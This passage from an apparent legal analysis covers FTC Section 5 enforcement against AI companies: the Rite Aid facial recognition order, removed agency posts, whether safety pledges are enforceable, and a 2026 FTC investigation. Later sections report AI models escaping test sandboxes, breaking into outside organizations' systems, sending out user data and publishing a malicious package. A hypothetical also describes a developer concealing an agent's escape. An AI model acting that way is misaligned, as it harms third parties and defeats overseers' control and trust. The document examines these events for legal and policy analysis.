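Rite Aid had not told customers about the system and had instructed employees to keep it secret. The FTC could have tried to present this as a deceptive omission, but it charged unfairness. The secrecy helped the FTC's case because people could hardly avoid a system they did not know about. The complaint was weakest on whether the benefits outweighed the injury. It covered this in one sentence without discussing whether the system had reduced theft, and a court might have asked for more.

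The case also gave a legal basis for Atleson's advice that companies should know the foreseeable risks of their AI products. The FTC has since treated failing to take basic precautions as unfair, at least where the technology leads to searches, public accusations and calls to the police.

A second count alleged that Rite Aid had violated a 2010 FTC order. That order settled charges that the company had misrepresented how well it protected personal information, and it required Rite Aid to maintain a documented security program and vet its vendors. The FTC alleged that since 2017 Rite Aid had given personal information to more than 420 outside providers and had often vetted them by phone, without keeping proper records. Outside assessors had warned the company in 2020 and 2022 about failures in its oversight of vendors. This count concerned vendor security rather than facial recognition, but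 it shows how long one deception case can bind a company. The complaint, filed when Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy, sought an injunction but not civil penalties.

The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores or online for five years. The FTC's *Decision and Order* also requires the company to delete the photos it collected and any models derived from them, and to tell third parties that received the material to do the same. Rite Aid must set up a monitoring program before it uses any other automated biometric system for security or surveillance, or returns to facial recognition after the ban. It must assess the risks in writing and test the system under realistic conditions, then repeat both at least once a year. The tests must measure how often the system is wrong and whether its error rate differs by characteristics such as race, sex or age. Rite Aid must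 also teach employees about the system's limits and their own tendency to trust automated results. At least once a month, it must review its watchlist and remove any photo that has caused two or more errors.

Rite Aid may not use a system without reliable scientific evidence that the system is likely to be accurate. It must also stop using a system if it has reason to believe that errors could cause substantial harm and it cannot promptly eliminate the risk. The company therefore has to justify using a system before anyone is harmed, which is a stricter duty than Section 5 places on businesses in general.

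The Commission approved the Rite Aid settlement 3–0, with no Republican commissioners in office. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya called the order "a baseline" for the industry, according to The Record, but the order binds only Rite Aid. The company said it fundamentally disagreed with the facial recognition allegations, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*.

### The posts the FTC removed

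Under Ferguson, the FTC has removed some of the guidance its staff wrote during Khan's tenure. Bellan (2025), in *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source*, identifies three AI posts:

| Post | Published |
|---|---|
| "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI" | October 2023 |
| "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" | July 10, 2024 |
| "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" | January 3, 2025 |

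The last of these disappeared between August 12 and 15, 2025, according to AI News' *The FTC Is Disappearing Blog Posts About AI* (2025). The FTC gave no reason and did not respond to a request for comment. Common Dreams reported a larger removal in March 2025, of four years of business guidance posts, some about AI. It called that removal potentially illegal, but the objection concerns the government's handling of public records and does not affect what Section 5 prohibits.

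The FTC appears not to have removed its two 2024 posts on privacy promises. The January post was apparently still on the agency's website in July 2026, and *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) still appeared in the agency's search listings in May.

Removing a staff post does not change the law, because the post never bound anyone. The statute, the 1983 policy statement and the Everalbum order all remain in force. By contrast, the Commission had to reopen the Rytr case and publish its reasons to undo that order. But removing a post makes the agency's thinking harder for companies to follow, and it may indicate which cases the current leadership wants to bring. Proskauer's *FTC Focus* (2026) describes the Commission as still enforcing consumer protection law but reconsidering which Khan-era theories would hold up in court.

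## Whether the same reasoning covers safety pledges

A safety pledge is an AI developer's public commitment to test, secure, limit or withhold its models to prevent serious harm. DoNotPay's customers bought a legal service and Everalbum's users stored their photos with the company, but many of the people a safety pledge protects will never use the developer's product. No court has decided whether Section 5 covers such a pledge, and the FTC has not announced a case that depends on one.

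### The pledges

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House on eight commitments, and eight more companies joined later. They promised to test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recounts that the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The first seven companies limited the commitments to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time.

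At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers agreed to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below a stated threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the best-known examples. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that companies revise such commitments unilaterally. It also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, which found that the frameworks have no common threshold for a dangerous capability.

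The newest pledge dates from September 29, 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls on dangerous capabilities, including measures to stop models from hacking other systems
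- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and that they were committed to the steps regardless, as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Former FTC Chair Khan called on Congress to help regulate AI and said, "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

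### The case for coverage

Four days after the White House announced the 2023 commitments, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* that they were already enforceable. It reasoned that the FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, including a promise to follow voluntary principles, whether the promise appears in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum. The 1983 policy statement also supports this argument, because the FTC presumes that claims significantly involving safety are material.

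The firm relied on cases about voluntary codes. In 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million for telling users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its advertising cookies, then placing the cookies anyway. The FTC also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code that required members to disclose how they collected data. But the agency could seek a penalty because Google was already under a 2011 FTC order that barred it from misrepresenting its compliance with privacy programs.

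The FTC also brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor or its successor, Privacy Shield, two programs for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Companies joined voluntarily by certifying to the US Commerce Department that they followed a set of privacy principles. These cases show that a promise can be enforceable even if a company makes it through a government program. However, both programs relied on the FTC as an enforcer from the start, and many of the companies had claimed a certification that had lapsed or that they had never obtained. A false statement about the present like this is easier to prove than a broken promise about future conduct. Kelley Drye also concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements.

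### Objections to coverage

One objection is that companies made several of these pledges to governments, whereas deception law protects consumers. The January 2024 staff post does not fully answer this objection, because its line about commitments counting "regardless of how or where" a company made them refers to commitments "to customers", as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. Kelley Drye answers it better by pointing out that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also published or explained the 2023 commitments on their own websites. The signatories of the 2026 accord mentioned customers directly, writing that the four layers would give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology. The objection is much stronger for a promise that a company makes only in a letter to a minister.

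Vague wording is a more serious problem. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, criticized the 2023 commitments as vague in an interview with Tech Brew (2023). Kelley Drye accepts that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" give companies leeway, but argues that some loose wording does not defeat a case because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement gives an ordinary consumer. The firm considers the promises of internal and external testing specific enough to enforce. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* supports this view, since it scores companies on how well they complied. Under the 2026 accord, the FTC could readily establish whether a company had hired an outside auditor, but it would struggle to prove that internal controls were not "robust".

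A company may also have meant its promise when it made it. Section 5 does not require intent, but a statement still has to be misleading when consumers rely on it, and a sincere plan that later changes may not be. The FTC could respond that a framework left on a company's website is a continuing claim about how the company operates, so it misleads anyone who reads it after the company has stopped following it. This argument is easier to make about the 2026 accord because the companies were already doing much of what they promised, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). A customer could reasonably take the pledge as a description of current practice. A company's right to revise its framework protects it when it announces a change, but not when it misdescribes what it is doing today.

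Many safety pledges address risks that fall mainly on people other than the developer's customers. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims are unlikely to have chosen a chatbot because of its developer's safety framework. The FTC's presumption that safety claims are material may not cover such pledges, since the tire buyers in the Firestone case were themselves in danger. But a claim can be material even when other people receive most of the benefit. The FTC polices environmental marketing, for example, although a buyer of recycled paper gains little personally from the recycling. Business customers also have their own reason to care about these pledges, because a company whose AI agent breaks into someone else's network may be liable for the damage. The FTC would probably still need evidence that a pledge mattered to buyers, such as a survey or sales records showing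 that they asked about it.

The First Amendment raises the hardest objection to dismiss. The government may prohibit misleading commercial speech, but speech on public questions has much stronger protection, and a safety framework can both promote a product and contribute to a policy debate. In 2002, the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public defense of conditions in its suppliers' factories was commercial speech, even though some of it appeared in letters to newspapers and universities. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. In comments on the FTC's 2026 accuracy proposal, the International Center for Law & Economics argued that constitutional law meaningfully limits the agency's authority over deception. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and its partners also opposed the proposal, but said they had always urged the FTC to police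 "genuine deception" and that the two positions were "not in tension". On that view, the First Amendment strongly protects a chief executive's essay on the dangers of AI but gives little protection to a false statement that a model passed a test.

### One pledge in four versions

A developer that sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a customer's computers, might publicly commit to keeping the agent out of systems it has no permission to enter. How the deception test applies depends on what the developer says next.

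In the first version, the developer's product page says that the agent passed an outside laboratory's containment test that it never took. The claim was false when the company published it, and the FTC can presume that it is material because it is an express claim about safety. The developer cannot defend itself by showing that the agent would have passed, because citing a test implies that the test took place. Apart from its subject, the case would be much like the one against Workado.

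In the second version, the developer publishes a system card, the report on testing that accompanies a new model. The developer says in the card that the agent stayed inside its sandbox, a sealed test environment, but omits a trial in which the agent escaped and entered a stranger's server. That is a misleading half-truth, and corporate buyers who study system cards could easily rely on it. Deception would be harder to show if the card did not discuss containment at all. In *International Harvester* (1984), the Commission declined to treat a tractor maker's silence about a fuel hazard as deceptive, although it found the failure to warn unfair.

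In the third version, the developer's framework includes a promise to stop training any agent that fails a containment test. A year later, the developer announces on its website and by email that it is dropping the promise, then resumes training an agent that failed. A deception case would probably fail if the original promise was sincere. The FTC's cases on retroactive changes to privacy terms would give it limited help, because the customers in those cases had already handed over their data, whereas a subscriber to an AI agent can cancel. The FTC would have a better argument on behalf of customers who had prepaid for a year because of the promise. It would also have a case if the company had secretly abandoned the policy months before announcing the change.

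In the fourth version, the developer signs an accord at the White House and promises to use an outside auditor, then dismisses the auditor six months later and tells nobody. If its website still advertises that it follows the accord, that statement is false, much like a claim to a lapsed Privacy Shield certification. The FTC would then have to show that the auditor mattered to customers, or persuade a court to presume that it did because the claim concerns safety. If the company never mentioned the accord to customers, the agency would have to argue that they learned of the promise from the signing ceremony and reasonably assumed it was still in effect. None of the precedents that Kelley Drye cites goes that far. California law addresses part of this problem by prohibiting large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their safety frameworks.

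### Unfairness without a promise

As in the Rite Aid case, the FTC does not need a pledge to act if a developer's conduct meets the unfairness test. The consultant Markus Brinsa argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026) that general anxiety about advanced AI would not meet the test, but that a significant risk of concrete harm could.

Several incidents in 2026 caused harm of that kind. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, it said its agents had sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. A Claude model from Anthropic published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before it was removed about an hour later. Brinsa also describes Anthropic tests in which Claude was told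 it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Claude models used the connection to enter three organizations' systems. The earliest incidents were in April, and Anthropic found them in late July.

The people and companies affected could hardly have protected themselves. The developers could argue that testing dangerous behavior benefits everyone, and that they had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards to do it. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have prevented what happened. But the benefits of a test do not excuse every way of running it, and Anthropic did not need a live internet connection for a test that was supposed to have none. The FTC would also want to know what executives knew. In September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models first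 broke into other organizations' systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The FTC's unfairness power is less suited to a catastrophe that has not happened. The agency would have to show that a particular practice was likely to cause substantial injury, and experts disagree widely about the probability of the worst outcomes. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes the unfairness power as wider than the deception power but more controversial. Holyoak, dissenting in the Rytr case, called the alleged injury speculative, and a skeptical judge might do the same with a safety pledge.

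### The 2026 investigation

On September 30, 2026, the day after the White House signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers their technology may pose to consumers. A spokesperson declined to say more, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the agency had opened the investigation that summer. The agency also planned to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relayed CBS's reporting. METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident, so its records could help the FTC check OpenAI's account.

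The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Much of what is known about them comes from one unnamed person:

| Date | What the FTC confirmed | What an unnamed source added |
|---|---|---|
| September 30 | An investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies | |
| October 14 | Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about potential consumer protection violations | More than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies |
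| October 26 | Demands for testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other AI companies | |

*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the October 14 demands, and *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) gives details from an unnamed source. If the source is right, the FTC could build a deception case by comparing what the companies told customers with their own records. The incident and safeguard records could also support an unfairness case. The agency has not said publicly which it is considering. On October 14, a group of state attorneys general separately sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about its chatbot's safety.

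Ferguson has publicly expressed distrust of AI companies, but he has not said that their safety pledges are enforceable. On September 15, he said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that request both new regulation and an exemption from antitrust law (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the previous week for permission to coordinate a slowdown with competitors. Walker reports that Ferguson later accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller rivals.

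He has also warned that humans are responsible for "rogue" AI (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*), and agreed with other officials that companies should not release unsafe systems. These remarks fit an unfairness case at least as well as a case about broken promises. In August, before the FTC confirmed the investigation, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) concluded that the agency was shifting its focus from broad theories about AI tools to concrete misrepresentations and other recognized violations of Section 5. A case over a false test result would fit that description better than one over an abandoned framework.

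Anthropic told prospective investors in October that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The company also warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. By early December 2026, the FTC had announced no complaint or settlement in the investigation.
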